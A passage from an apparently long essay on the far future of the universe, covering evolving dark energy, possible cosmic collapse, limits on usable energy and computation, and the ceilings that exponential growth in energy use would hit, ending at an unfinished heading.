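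*Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) shows how much the evidence for changing dark energy can depend on nearby supernovae. In an analysis of DESI's first-year data, Gialamas and his colleagues dropped the 194 nearest supernovae from a sample of more than 1,800. The changing model's advantage over the constant one fell from 12.9 to 0.9, measured by the drop in chi-squared (a standard score of misfit). This test can't distinguish a calibration error from a real change, because recent changes in dark energy show up best in nearby supernovae. It also applies less well to DESI's three-year data, which favour change even without supernovae.

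Camilleri and colleagues reject one version of the criticism. Critics had compared the supernovae that appear in two catalogues and found that the near ones had shifted in brightness relative to the distant ones. Camilleri and colleagues attribute the shift largely to well-founded improvements in the modelling of supernovae and their host galaxies, and to the critics' neglect of corrections for the explosions that each survey misses. But removing the nearest 687 supernovae from their own catalogue, about a quarter of the total, still shifts the best fit by about 2 sigma.

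In 2025, a group at Yonsei University in Seoul argued that supernovae from younger stars look fainter, even after the usual corrections. Distant supernovae come from younger stars on average, so astronomers would place them too far away and overestimate the acceleration. After correcting for this, the group concluded that the expansion has already begun to slow. The best joint fit to DESI and microwave background data, without supernovae, leaves some room for this. It puts *w* at −0.42 today, which would make dark energy too weak to accelerate the expansion, though the error is 0.21.

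The 2026 catalogue gives little support for such a large correction. Camilleri and colleagues calculated a number that is negative if the expansion was accelerating about 2.5 billion years ago, and got −0.418 ± 0.021. The number changed by 0.001 when they replaced their standard treatment with one that models the ages of the stars. Their age model differs from the Yonsei group's, so the test doesn't directly refute the Yonsei measurements, but it shows that accounting for age doesn't necessarily eliminate the acceleration.

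Other explanations place the error in the microwave background data or in the rest of the standard model. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) notes that an older release of Planck data shows more bending of light by gravity than the standard model predicts, which might affect the results. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier start to the era when starlight ionised the gas between galaxies, changes in how the first atoms formed, and unusual behaviour of dark matter. Slightly curved space would also reduce the mismatch, and Camilleri and colleagues find a 2.6 sigma preference for it. In several of these cases dark energy could still be constant, and the limit on travel would stay close to 16.5 billion light years.

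### Why the fitted line is no forecast

The line w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a) describes the past, when *a* was between 0 and 1. If we extend it to the time when distances have doubled, *a* is 2 and *w* is w₀ − wₐ. The published best fits give very different values of *w* at that time.

| Data | w₀ | wₐ | *w* when distances have doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESI and microwave background | −0.42 | −1.75 | +1.33 |
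| The same, with Union3.1 supernovae | −0.719 | −0.95 | +0.23 |
| The same, with recalibrated Dark Energy Survey supernovae | −0.803 | −0.72 | −0.08 |
| Full Dark Energy Survey, DESI and background | −0.82 | −0.63 | −0.19 |
| 2,884 supernovae, galaxy spacing and background | −0.861 | −0.60 | −0.26 |

All five values are above −1/3, so dark energy would no longer push space apart. The last is so close to this threshold that the error in wₐ, nearly 0.2, could put it on either side. The formula gives absurd results further into the future. With the values from the largest supernova catalogue, *w* passes +1 (for radiation it is only 1/3) when distances are about four times today's, and then rises forever.

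Physics does not require *w* to follow a straight line. Anchordoqui and Lüst describe the formula as a first-order expansion, the simplest approximation to a curve near a chosen point. It is convenient for testing whether *w* has changed, but it can't be used to determine what dark energy is or what it will do next.

Other curves fit the same past almost as well. Gialamas and colleagues tried several, which all improve on constant dark energy by similar amounts, but their best-fit values for *w* today range from −0.77 to +0.45. The data show more clearly that the density has recently fallen than how fast it is falling now.

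Assuming a straight line can also give a misleading picture of the past. The best fits have *w* below −1 several billion years ago, which would mean that dark energy was growing denser then. Simple theories do not allow this. Gialamas and colleagues find that models whose *w* never goes below −1 still fit within 2 sigma, so the early growth may come from fitting a straight line to a late, sudden change. Even if that growth was real, the fits have *w* rising from below −1 to above it, whereas a Big Rip would require *w* to stay below −1.

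### Models that end in collapse

Forecasting the universe's future requires a theory of what dark energy is. Most candidates involve a field that fills space and acts like a ball on a hillside. Rapid expansion acts like friction and holds the ball near the top, where its energy looks constant. As the expansion slows, the ball starts to roll and dark energy weakens. If the valley floor lies above zero energy, some dark energy remains and the expansion continues for ever, but if it lies below zero, the universe eventually collapses.

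Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, calculate when the universe would collapse. In their model, dark energy is the sum of a field with positive energy and a constant negative energy. Relative to the universe's total density today, the two parts are 2.33 and −1.61, which add up to the observed 0.72. As the field rolls down its potential, its energy density falls and the negative part comes to dominate. The expansion stops about 11 billion years from now, when cosmic distances are 1.69 times today's, and the universe collapses roughly 9 billion years later. Its total lifespan would be 33.3 billion years, of which about 20 billion remain.

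The figure of 20 billion years comes from a single best-fit point and is one possible timing for a collapse. Luu and colleagues report that many other combinations fit the data nearly as well, and that current observations hardly constrain the size of the negative constant. Their model also works with a positive constant, and its best fit in that case is close to the standard model. They set that option aside mainly because of the 4.2 sigma result, which has since weakened to a little over 3 sigma.

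Gialamas and colleagues instead estimate how likely the valley floor is to lie below zero. They use a field whose hill and valleys have the same shape as those of the Higgs field in particle physics, and find a 93.8 percent probability of a negative floor. That figure applies only within their model, so it is not the overall probability that the universe will collapse. It also depends on the priors, the ranges of values that the team considered equally likely before looking at the data.

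Gialamas's later account gives good reasons for caution. The best-fitting point is in the other 6.2 percent, where the floor is positive and the universe expands for ever. It also lies close to the edge of the range the team allowed for one parameter, and requires the field to have started within about 10⁻⁴⁶ of the top of its hill, in the natural units for such a field. Nobody has explained why it would start there. The 93.8 percent figure also doesn't show when a collapse would happen, because a floor just below zero could delay it almost indefinitely.

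Ngo gets a lifespan of about 35 billion years for the universe from another hill-shaped model. This adds little evidence that the universe will collapse, even though it seems to agree with Luu and colleagues. The hill in Ngo's model has no floor, so the field always rolls into negative energy, and the collapse follows from the choice of model.

### Reach and time in each future

No one seems to have published a recalculation of the affectable universe for changing dark energy, but the calculation behind the standard figure works just as well for these futures. Light leaving now would cover about 8 billion comoving light years in the next 11 billion years whether dark energy stays constant, fades along the fitted line, or follows the collapse model of Luu and colleagues, but the three futures differ after that.

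If dark energy fades along the line fitted to the largest supernova catalogue, its density will fall to 43 percent of today's value when distances have doubled, and to about two millionths of it when they have grown tenfold. Matter would then dominate the expansion, which would keep slowing for ever. Light would pass the standard limit of 16.5 billion light years after roughly 35 billion years and keep going, so the Local Group would never become permanently isolated.

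Even so, distant galaxies would take a very long time to reach. When matter dominates the expansion, the comoving distance light has covered (its distance with the expansion factored out) grows as the cube root of time, so doubling it takes eight times as long. A slow craft that coasted would still have a maximum range, because the comoving distance it covered each year would shrink too quickly. To travel without limit, it would have to keep restoring its speed.

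If dark energy weakens for a while and then settles at a lower positive value, the limit returns at a greater distance. That distance depends on the final value, which present data cannot determine.

A collapse would reduce the time available to settlers far more than the distance they could travel. In the model of Luu and colleagues, distances never exceed 1.69 times today's, so light would cover at least 11.5 billion comoving light years before the end. Adding up the whole path gives roughly 14 billion, not far short of the standard figure. A coasting craft would speed up during the contraction, for the same reason that it slows down during expansion. But settlers who arrived late would have little time left. The longest-lived stars could shine for 17 trillion years, but if the universe ended in 20 billion, they would shine for only about a thousandth of that time. A collapse would also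 rule out any plan to live forever on a fixed store of energy by running more and more slowly as the universe cools.

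## How long usable energy lasts

If the universe does not collapse, how long a civilisation can last depends on how much energy it can collect and how slowly it can use it. In the standard cosmological model, the energy it can collect has a definite limit. Physicists have argued since 1979 about how slowly it can use that energy.

### What there is to use

Ord puts the total energy of the affectable universe at about 10⁷⁰ joules, equivalent to 10⁵³ kilograms of mass. Dark energy makes up 69 percent of it. Nobody knows how to make dark energy do work, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, regard it as unusable in principle. If they are wrong, it would far exceed every other source, because its total grows as space expands. Nearly all of the rest is matter. They list how much of each kind of matter a civilisation could reach with probes of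 different speeds. Probes travelling at 99 percent of light speed could reach about 13 billion light years.

| Kind of matter | Share of all matter | Mass in reach at 50% of light speed (kg) | At 99% (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter | 85% | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10⁵² |
| Gas between galaxies | 14% | 9 × 10⁴⁹ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Stars, living and dead | 0.8% | 5 × 10⁴⁸ | 2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Gas inside galaxies | 0.3% | 2 × 10⁴⁸ | 6 × 10⁴⁹ |
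| Black holes | 0.02% | 2 × 10⁴⁷ | 6 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Planets and other solid matter | 0.001% | 7 × 10⁴⁵ | 3 × 10⁴⁷ |

Dark matter and the gas between galaxies account for about 99 percent of all matter. Dark matter barely interacts with anything we can build, and the gas is so thin that gathering it may never yield more energy than it uses. A civilisation might therefore have to get its energy from the remaining 1 percent.

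Ord estimates that the 20 billion galaxies of the affectable universe contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with an average mass half that of the Sun. The upper figure is too high, since that many stars would weigh more than all the matter in the region. Scaling up the stellar mass in the table to the whole affectable universe gives about 4 × 10²⁰ stars of that average mass, so even 10²¹ is on the high side.

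A typical star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into light over its whole life. Matter that spirals into a black hole converts a much larger share, because it heats up and shines before it falls in. It releases 5.7 percent of its mass if the black hole doesn't spin, roughly 80 times the share for a star, and in theory about 42 percent if the hole spins as fast as possible. Anyone who could build a power station around a black hole would lose little by letting the stars shine unused for a few billion years, which is another reason a late start matters less than it seems to.

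### When stars and their remains run out

*A Dying Universe* (Adams and Laughlin, 1997) gives the standard timetable for stars, galaxies and black holes over the next 10¹⁰⁰ years. Most of the dates below come from it, but the lower bound for proton decay is newer and the black hole dates use the usual textbook formula.

| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| Star formation ends and the smallest stars burn out | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
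| Galaxies lose most of their dead stars to empty space | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Protons decay, if they decay at all | 10³⁴ to 10²⁰⁰ |
| A black hole as heavy as the Sun evaporates | 2 × 10⁶⁷ |
| A black hole as heavy as 100 billion Suns evaporates | 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

Small stars last longest because they burn their hydrogen slowly and use a larger share of it. The Sun can burn only the hydrogen in its core, but a star below about a quarter of the Sun's mass mixes its gas from centre to surface and eventually burns nearly all its hydrogen. Such stars also brighten as they age. Adams and Laughlin calculate that a trillion years from now the Milky Way will still shine with the light of about 10 billion Suns, even though every Sun-like star that exists today will have burned out.

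New stars need gas, and at the present rate of star formation a typical spiral galaxy would use up its supply in 5 to 15 billion years. But the rate falls as the gas thins, and dying stars return some of their gas, so star formation continues for between one trillion and a hundred trillion years. By coincidence, the last small stars die at about the time when star formation ends.

White dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of ordinary stars, will then hold 88 percent of the mass left in stellar remains. Another 10 percent will be in brown dwarfs, which were too small to ignite and still have nearly all their hydrogen. A civilisation that had mastered fusion could use that hydrogen as fuel. In a galaxy like ours, two brown dwarfs will collide and form a new star about once every 100 billion years.

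A white dwarf could stay faintly warm for much longer if dark matter consists of particles that annihilate each other when they meet. The star would capture these particles, and their annihilation inside it would produce about 10¹⁴ watts, several times present human power use, until around 10²⁵ years from now. However, nobody has detected such particles. If protons decay after about 10³⁷ years, their decay would provide a final 400 watts in each white dwarf, but it would also consume the star.

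Proton decay is the largest uncertainty in the timetable. Many theories that unify the forces of nature predict it, but by such different routes that the predicted lifetimes span more than 150 powers of ten. Experiments have not yet detected it, which implies a lifetime of at least about 10³⁴ years for the most popular routes. If protons do decay, every planet, body and machine made of atoms will eventually disintegrate, however much fuel is stored.

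### Living on black holes

Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that a black hole gives off a faint glow, at a temperature inversely proportional to its mass *M*. The mass cubed in its lifetime follows in a few steps. A glowing surface radiates in proportion to its area times the fourth power of its temperature. The area of a black hole grows as *M*² and the fourth power of its temperature falls as 1/*M*⁴, so its power falls as 1/*M*². Dividing the mass by the power gives

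lifetime ∝ M³

and a hole ten times heavier lasts a thousand times longer. Adams and Laughlin's own figures are about a hundred times shorter than those in the table. Their formula divides by the number of kinds of particle the hole emits, which may explain the difference. On these timescales it hardly matters.

A black hole as heavy as the Sun emits about 10⁻²⁸ watts. If the Milky Way contains a hundred million black holes left by dead stars, as is commonly estimated, together they would supply around 10⁻²⁰ watts, and the giant black hole at its centre would add even less. A black hole also can't start to shrink until its surroundings are colder than it is, which takes some 300 billion years for one solar mass. Evaporation therefore sets a final date for the energy stored in black holes, but it's hard to imagine anyone living on the power it releases. A civilisation that wanted power from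 a black hole would feed it matter, or slow its spin, long before it evaporated.

Hawking calculated his result from two well-tested theories, and almost all physicists accept it, but no one has observed the predicted glow from a real black hole.

### Do dead stars evaporate too?

If protons are stable, white dwarfs could last up to 10¹¹⁰⁰ years, until extremely slow fusion in their cores makes them explode. Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024) argue in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* that white dwarfs will last only about 10⁷⁸ years.

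Their idea starts from an effect in electricity. Quantum theory describes empty space as full of pairs of particles that appear and vanish at once, and a strong enough electric field can pull a pair apart and make both particles real. Falcke and colleagues propose that the uneven pull of gravity around any massive object does the same, so that black holes would not be the only things to evaporate. In their calculation the lifetime depends almost entirely on density:

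lifetime ∝ density^(−3/2)

A dense white dwarf lasts 3.3 × 10⁷⁸ years, a neutron star about 10⁶⁸ years and the Moon 3 × 10⁸⁹ years. These estimates treat each object as a ball of uniform density and use only the first terms of an infinite series. They also do not explain how such tiny losses of energy could add up to destroy a proton.

Most of the criticism concerns the underlying formula, which the same three physicists published in 2023. Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla (2023), in *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"*, tested it on cases with known answers. For a purely magnetic field, where exact theory predicts no particles, the formula leads to a probability greater than one. It also predicts particles of light in a smoothly expanding universe, where there should be none. Hertzberg and Loeb (2023), in *Inconsistency with De Sitter Spacetime*, applied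 it to a universe that contains only dark energy and got a temperature 4.3 times too high and a particle creation rate 52 times too high.

*Complex effective actions and gravitational pair creation* (Akhmedov, Diakonov and Schubert, 2024) raises the objection most directly relevant to white dwarfs. The 2023 calculation treats time as a fourth dimension of space, a common mathematical shortcut. The 2024 paper shows that this shortcut drops a condition. When the condition is restored, an unchanging gravitational field, such as that of a lone white dwarf, creates no pairs, at least at this level of approximation. The same condition appears in the formulas of *Pair creation in weak gravity and gauge backgrounds* (Franchino-Viñas, Varacalli and Zanusso, 2026). Its worked example is two stars orbiting each other, whose gravitational field changes over time.

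The three physicists partly responded in *Particle Creation in a Cosmological Background in Analogy to the Schwinger Effect* (van Suijlekom, Wondrak and Falcke, 2025). They explain that their earlier method amounts to assuming the surroundings are already warm, and say that variations on it give "both supporting and contrasting results". They then study a universe whose size changes for a while and then settles. The slower the change, the colder the particles it creates, which fits the critics' view that a changing field creates the particles. I would therefore not rely on the figure of 10⁷⁸ years.

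 The figure remains a conjecture, and it would matter only if protons did not decay first.

### Dyson's plan for unlimited thought

Any store of energy is finite, however long matter lasts. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time Without End* (1979) that a civilisation could still think for ever by using its store more and more slowly.

Dyson assumed that a living thing could run at any temperature *T*, and that its speed of thought would be proportional to *T*. Each thought gives off a fixed amount of disorder, so its energy cost is proportional to *T* as well. Halving the temperature halves the speed of thought but cuts power use to a quarter. Over all future time,

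total thought ∝ ∫ T dt and total energy ∝ ∫ T² dt

If the temperature fell with time *t* as t^(−3/4), the total number of thoughts would grow without limit, but the total energy needed for them would be finite.

Dyson saw a problem with waste heat. A cold object made of a given number of electrons can radiate no faster than in proportion to *T*³, but its thinking produces heat in proportion to *T*². Below a certain temperature it would make heat faster than it could shed it. His answer was hibernation. The creatures would think for a shrinking fraction of the time, proportional to *T*, and go on cooling while they slept. This adds one power of *T* to each sum:

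total thought ∝ ∫ T² dt and total energy ∝ ∫ T³ dt

If life's temperature falls with time t as t^(−2/5), it could think without limit on a finite amount of energy. Progress would be very slow, because each doubling of the total amount of thought would require 32 times as much elapsed time. But Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live for ever on the energy the Sun radiates in eight hours.

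Dyson's calculations are mathematically correct, but his assumption that life can adapt to any temperature, however low, is a guess, which he presented as a hypothesis. He also assumed that the universe would keep getting colder.

### The temperature floor

Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman disputed that last assumption in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000). In an accelerating universe, every observer has a horizon that in theory glows faintly, much as a black hole does. Its temperature depends only on the final expansion rate and is between 2 × 10⁻³⁰ and 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin.

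The radiation left over from the Big Bang now keeps empty space at 2.7 K. That temperature halves whenever cosmic distances double, so it would reach its minimum after about a hundred doublings, or 1.2 trillion years. (Ord gives 1.4 trillion years, as do Sandberg and colleagues.) After that, the surroundings get no colder, so each thought requires some minimum amount of energy, and a finite store of energy can power only a finite number of thoughts.

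This conclusion can almost be proved if dark energy is constant and the cosmic horizon glows. The glow is an untested prediction and would be far too faint for any instrument to detect. If dark energy faded away, as some fits to recent surveys allow, the temperature floor would disappear, and temperature would no longer rule out Dyson's plan.

Krauss and Starkman also raised two objections that don't depend on acceleration. Sleepers need an alarm clock, and a clock that runs forever uses energy and eventually fails. Quantum theory also allows a finite system only separate energy levels, so it can't keep giving up smaller and smaller amounts of heat. Dyson replied that thought might avoid the second problem by being continuous, like a slide rule, instead of digital. His reply doesn't address the minimum temperature set by acceleration.

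Size is another obstacle to endless survival. Ord notes that some schemes need structures that grow without limit, but nothing larger than 17.3 billion light years in radius can hold together. Colder radiation also has longer waves, and at the floor temperature a typical wave would be more than 100 billion light years long, so no radiator could be large enough to emit it efficiently.

### The price of erasing a bit

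Landauer's principle replaces Dyson's guess about the cost of thought with a law of physics. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total disorder to fall, so the disorder that leaves the memory has to turn up somewhere else. At room temperature the minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Against the present background of 2.7 K it is a hundred times lower, and at the temperature floor it would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Laboratory experiments have come close to the room-temperature limit with single microscopic beads.

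Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but not for computation itself. A reversible computer can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run backwards to its starting state, which in principle uses almost no energy. But any real machine makes errors, and correcting them requires erasing information. Creating blank memory takes the same minimum energy. The energy supply therefore limits how many errors a civilisation can correct, though how much thinking it could do per correction is unknown.

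### Waiting for the cold

Sandberg and colleagues argue that if a joule erases more bits when the universe is colder, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should collect its fuel, wait about a trillion years and only then start computing. The ratio between today's background temperature and the lowest it will reach gives a gain of up to 10³⁰. With that gain, Earth's mass alone would power more computing in the far future than the observable universe could power now. The researchers offered this as a possible reason nobody has seen aliens.

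The multiplier is an extrapolation over 30 powers of ten, and the paper's own examples show how much it depends on computing slowly. A computer heats itself as it works, so it can stay near the minimum temperature only if it runs extremely slowly. One example is a civilisation the size of a supercluster, 326 million light years across, that converts all its ordinary matter into energy.

| Working temperature | Power | How long the fuel lasts | Bits erased |
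|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ K | 6 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 10⁹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ |
| Close to 10⁻³⁰ K | 10⁻⁷⁵ W | about 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ |

(Sandberg and colleagues print 10⁸⁰ for the first case, but their power, duration and temperature multiply out to 10⁹⁰.)

In the coldest case, each erased bit would force a pause of 10¹⁷ years while the heat escaped. The fuel would have to last 10¹³⁰ years, until long after the heaviest black holes had evaporated. If protons decay after about 10³³ years, only the case in the table's first row is possible. The gain over using the same energy at today's background temperature would then be about 350,000, still large but far below 10³⁰. If matter survived for 10¹⁰⁰ years, the gain would be around 10²².

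Below about 10⁻⁸ K, further cooling no longer makes memory more reliable, because bits then flip mainly through quantum tunnelling, which cold does not prevent. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that when the universe reaches this temperature, about 270 billion years from now, would be another sensible time to start computing. Ord doubts that anyone could build a reliable computer for such temperatures and treats the whole gain from waiting as an upper bound.

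Charles Bennett, who worked out much of the theory of reversible computing, criticised the proposal in a 2019 comment with Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel. They accept Landauer's principle but reject the assumption that a computer must dump its disorder into the cosmic background. The present universe is full of systems that are far from their most disordered state, and a computer can transfer its disorder to them instead. Erasing one bit then uses up one bit of order, whatever the temperature or date. A civilisation with access to such a reservoir therefore gains nothing by sleeping until the universe cools.

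Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned this kind of payment themselves, with a store of aligned atomic spins as the example. They thought that making the store would take work unless someone found one ready-made. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel's point is that ready-made ones are everywhere. I find no flaw in it as physics, and

 it undermines the case for sleeping more than the arithmetic of cold. Once the reservoirs are full, waste heat has to go into the background, and from then on a colder background does make each joule go further.

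### Gathering matter before it recedes

A civilisation that plans for the era of isolation, when no galaxy outside its own group is in reach, has a reason to bring matter home first. Moving a galaxy's worth of matter takes fuel, and the only fuel on hand is the matter itself. For a perfect rocket, which turns its fuel entirely into light, the share of the mass left after it reaches a speed of β times that of light is

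√((1 − β) / (1 + β))

The cargo must at least cancel the speed at which its galaxy recedes to get home. If the galaxy recedes at half the speed of light, 58 percent of the mass could set off for home, and at nine tenths of light speed, 23 percent could. Sandberg and colleagues add this up for all distances out to where galaxies recede at the speed of light, and find that 35 percent of the mass gets home. That is about 12,000 times the mass of a typical supercluster.

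That total assumes someone is already there to launch the cargo. If colonists must first travel out at the speed of light, the galaxies recede further in the meantime, and the share drops to 7.7 percent, or 2,700 superclusters.

The calculation uses the exact rocket equation but assumes a hypothetical engine. It also ignores the acceleration of cosmic expansion and the need to stop on arrival. Braking by rocket from the same speed would reduce the 58 percent to 33 percent. The calculation also counts dark matter and thin gas as both fuel and cargo. Without them, the yield falls by a factor of about a hundred, before allowing for the energy needed to escape each cluster's gravity. Sandberg and colleagues still expect a civilisation could enlarge its supercluster's supply by a few powers of ten.

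The physicist Dan Hooper described a less extravagant version in *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018), in which a civilisation surrounds each star with collectors and uses the star's own light to propel it home. This works best for stars between 0.2 and 1 times the mass of the Sun, because heavier stars burn out on the way and lighter ones are too dim to propel themselves fast enough. Hooper finds that a civilisation could harvest stars from several tens of megaparsecs away, or somewhat over 100 million light years, which would give it several thousand times as much usable energy as the Local Group alone.

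How much other galaxies can contribute depends on whether computation will take less energy as the universe cools. Ord considers a billion galaxies that compute early and send their results home before cosmic expansion isolates them. He compares these with a single galaxy that computes 500 billion years from now. If computation does take less energy by then, the single galaxy may get about as much done. Imported matter would keep its value, because its owners could save it for later, but results computed in distant galaxies would add very little.

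A civilisation could also move to a galaxy cluster instead of hauling stars across intergalactic space. The Virgo cluster already holds around 1,000 galaxies that gravity will keep together, and larger clusters lie further away. Settlers who reached one before it receded out of range would have all its matter within their own gravitationally bound group.

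## When growing energy use reaches physical ceilings

A civilisation that spends its energy slowly enough could last for trillions of years. If its energy use instead grows by a fixed percentage every year, it will outgrow even an enormous supply within a few thousand years. After *t* years of growth at rate *r*, energy use is e^(*rt*) times what it is today. Setting this equal to the most that a source can provide, and solving for *t*, gives

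t = k / r, where k = ln(ceiling / present use)

Because *k* is a logarithm, the size of the ceiling matters much less than the growth rate. Doubling the ceiling adds 0.69 to *k*, which delays reaching it by 69 years at 1 percent growth and 23 years at 3 percent. Tripling the growth rate cuts the time to reach a given ceiling by two-thirds.

Nachtrieb and Smith compare a series of energy ceilings with present use, which is 633 exajoules a year. The sunlight striking Earth carries 8,650 times as much energy, so *k*, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is 9.1. The Sun's whole output, which a Dyson swarm could in principle collect, is 1.9 × 10¹³ times present use, so *k* is 30.6.

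| Ceiling | k | Years at 1% growth | At 3% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight striking Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 300 | 60 |
| Fusion fuel in the oceans | 19.3 to 22.0 | 1,930 | 680 | 150 |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,020 | 200 |
| New stars needed faster than light allows | 43.6 at 1%, 40.3 at 3%, 35.5 at 15% | 4,360 | 1,340 | 240 |

The 15 percent column uses their growth rate for AI's electricity use. They call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step" if AI's demand keeps growing. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved there. The choice of growth rate is more open to question than the arithmetic.

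The fusion fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that seawater contains in small amounts. At present use it would last 25 billion years, but at 1 percent growth it would run out in less than 2,000. (A store of fuel runs out when total past use equals the store, so here *k* depends slightly on the growth rate.)

More exotic sources would not help for long. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024) point out in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* that a civilisation might find ways to use a star's mass directly, which would yield more energy than its light. But even if people could turn the entire Sun into energy, it would last only 5,600 years at 1 percent annual growth in energy use. If all 10⁷⁰ joules in the affectable universe could be delivered to us, they would last just under 11,000 years.

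### The speed of light

Growth beyond the Sun's output means adding other stars, and the speed of light limits how fast anyone can do that. Suppose a civilisation uses all the starlight within a sphere of radius *X*. For its power to grow at rate *r*, the volume of the sphere must grow at rate *r*, and the radius at a third of that. The edge therefore has to move outwards at a speed of *rX*/3. Since this can't exceed the speed of light, *c*, exponential growth must end by the time

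X = 3c / r

This happens at a radius of 300 light years if growth is 1 percent a year, 100 light years if it is 3 percent, and only 20 light years if it is 15 percent. By then the civilisation would have used only a tiny part of the Milky Way. On Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the stars within a radius of 100 light years together emit about 17,000 times as much light as the Sun. At 3 percent growth, energy use would reach that total only 320 years after it reached the Sun's full output.

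With slower ships, growth reaches its limit sooner. At a tenth of light speed, *k* falls by 6.9, and growth at 3 percent ends after about 1,110 years instead of 1,340. At a hundredth of light speed, the formula gives a radius of one light year, less than the distance to the nearest star, so growth at 3 percent would have to stop once energy use equaled the Sun's output.

Kardashev calculated in 1964 that at 1 percent annual growth, humanity's energy use would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and the output of 100 billion stars in 5,800, according to *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024). He did not take the speed of light into account. The second date is impossible because light would travel only 2,600 light years between the two dates, which is too short a distance to reach that many stars.

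Energy use could still grow after this point, but no longer exponentially. If the edge of the settled region moved outward at light speed, power would grow at most as the cube of the region's radius. At a radius of 1,000 light years, the growth rate would have fallen to 0.3 percent a year, and it would keep falling.

Annual growth in energy use of 1 percent or more must therefore end within a few centuries or a few millennia. Billions of years are available for reaching other galaxies, so a civilisation that lasts will spend nearly all its history with energy use growing much more slowly than it does today, or not at all.

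### Waste heat

On Earth, heat becomes a problem before sunlight or fusion fuel runs out. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space, and Earth can only radiate more by getting warmer. The power it radiates grows as the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin. Earth absorbs about 70 percent of the sunlight that strikes it, or 6,050 times human energy use. Warming it from temperature T₀ to T therefore takes extra heat equal to

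6,050 × ((T / T₀)⁴ − 1)

times present energy use, and *k* is the natural logarithm of that number.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, 373 K, at a *k* of about 10. But they start from about 254 K, the temperature at which the whole planet radiates to space, rather than from the surface temperature, which the greenhouse effect keeps at about 288 K. Starting from 254 K, the bracket in the formula equals 3.65, the heat needed is 22,000 times present use, and *k* is 10.0. Starting from 288 K, the bracket equals 1.81, the heat needed is 11,000 times present use, and *k* is 9.3. At 1 percent annual growth, the correction brings boiling forward by about 70 years.

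Earth would become dangerous for people and most other life long before it boiled. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, choose two lower thresholds. One is 6 °C of warming, which, if rapid, causes biodiversity to collapse worldwide in some ecological models. The other is 42 °C, at which so much water vapour rises into the upper atmosphere that the planet could gradually lose its oceans.

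| Warming from waste heat alone | Heat needed, as a multiple of present energy use | k | Years at 1% growth | At 3% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 256 | 5.5 | 550 | 180 | 37 |
| 6 °C | 520 | 6.3 | 630 | 210 | 42 |
| 42 °C | 4,400 | 8.4 | 840 | 280 | 56 |
| 85 °C (boiling) | 11,000 | 9.3 | 930 | 310 | 62 |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that 1 percent annual growth in energy use would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They count from the start of industrial growth, around 1800. The times in the table are shorter because they start from today, when energy use is already about thirty times higher than it was then.

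The formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. In the formula, each extra watt per square metre warms the surface by about 0.3 °C. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis, 2025) uses a value of about 1 °C for warming by carbon dioxide. If waste heat had the same effect, 3 °C of warming would take only about 76 times present energy use. That would lower *k* to 4.3, and the warming would arrive after 430 years at 1 percent growth or about 145 years at 3 percent.

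Waste heat is still a minor cause of warming. Balbi and Lingam estimate it at 0.04 watts per square metre averaged over the globe, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. However, waste heat would remain even if nuclear power replaced every energy source that emits carbon dioxide.

How much heat an energy source adds depends on what would have happened to the energy otherwise. Coal, oil, gas, uranium and deuterium would have kept their energy stored, so using them adds new heat. Wind and water power add little or none, because the energy they capture would have turned into heat anyway.

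Solar panels fall in between, because they absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. Black panels on ground that reflects 30 percent of sunlight would add 0.3 watts of heat per watt of electricity if they were perfectly efficient, and 1.5 watts if they were 20 percent efficient. Panels on dark ground would add much less. Power beamed down from collectors in orbit would add its full amount as heat, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed Earth.

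People therefore could not use all the sunlight that reaches Earth and still live on its surface. Absorbing all the sunlight that Earth now reflects into space would warm the planet by about 27 °C, according to the simple formula, and would leave no light for plants.

A sunshade could offset waste heat by blocking some sunlight. Even if it blocked all sunlight, Earth at its current temperature could shed heat equal to only 6,050 times present energy use. Growth of 1 percent a year would reach that limit in 870 years (*k* = 8.7). Moving heavy industry into space avoids the problem, since machines there can radiate their heat without warming Earth. Balbi and Lingam treat this as one of two ways for a technological species to survive its own growth. The other is to stop growing, or at least slow greatly.

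### How fast energy use is likely to grow

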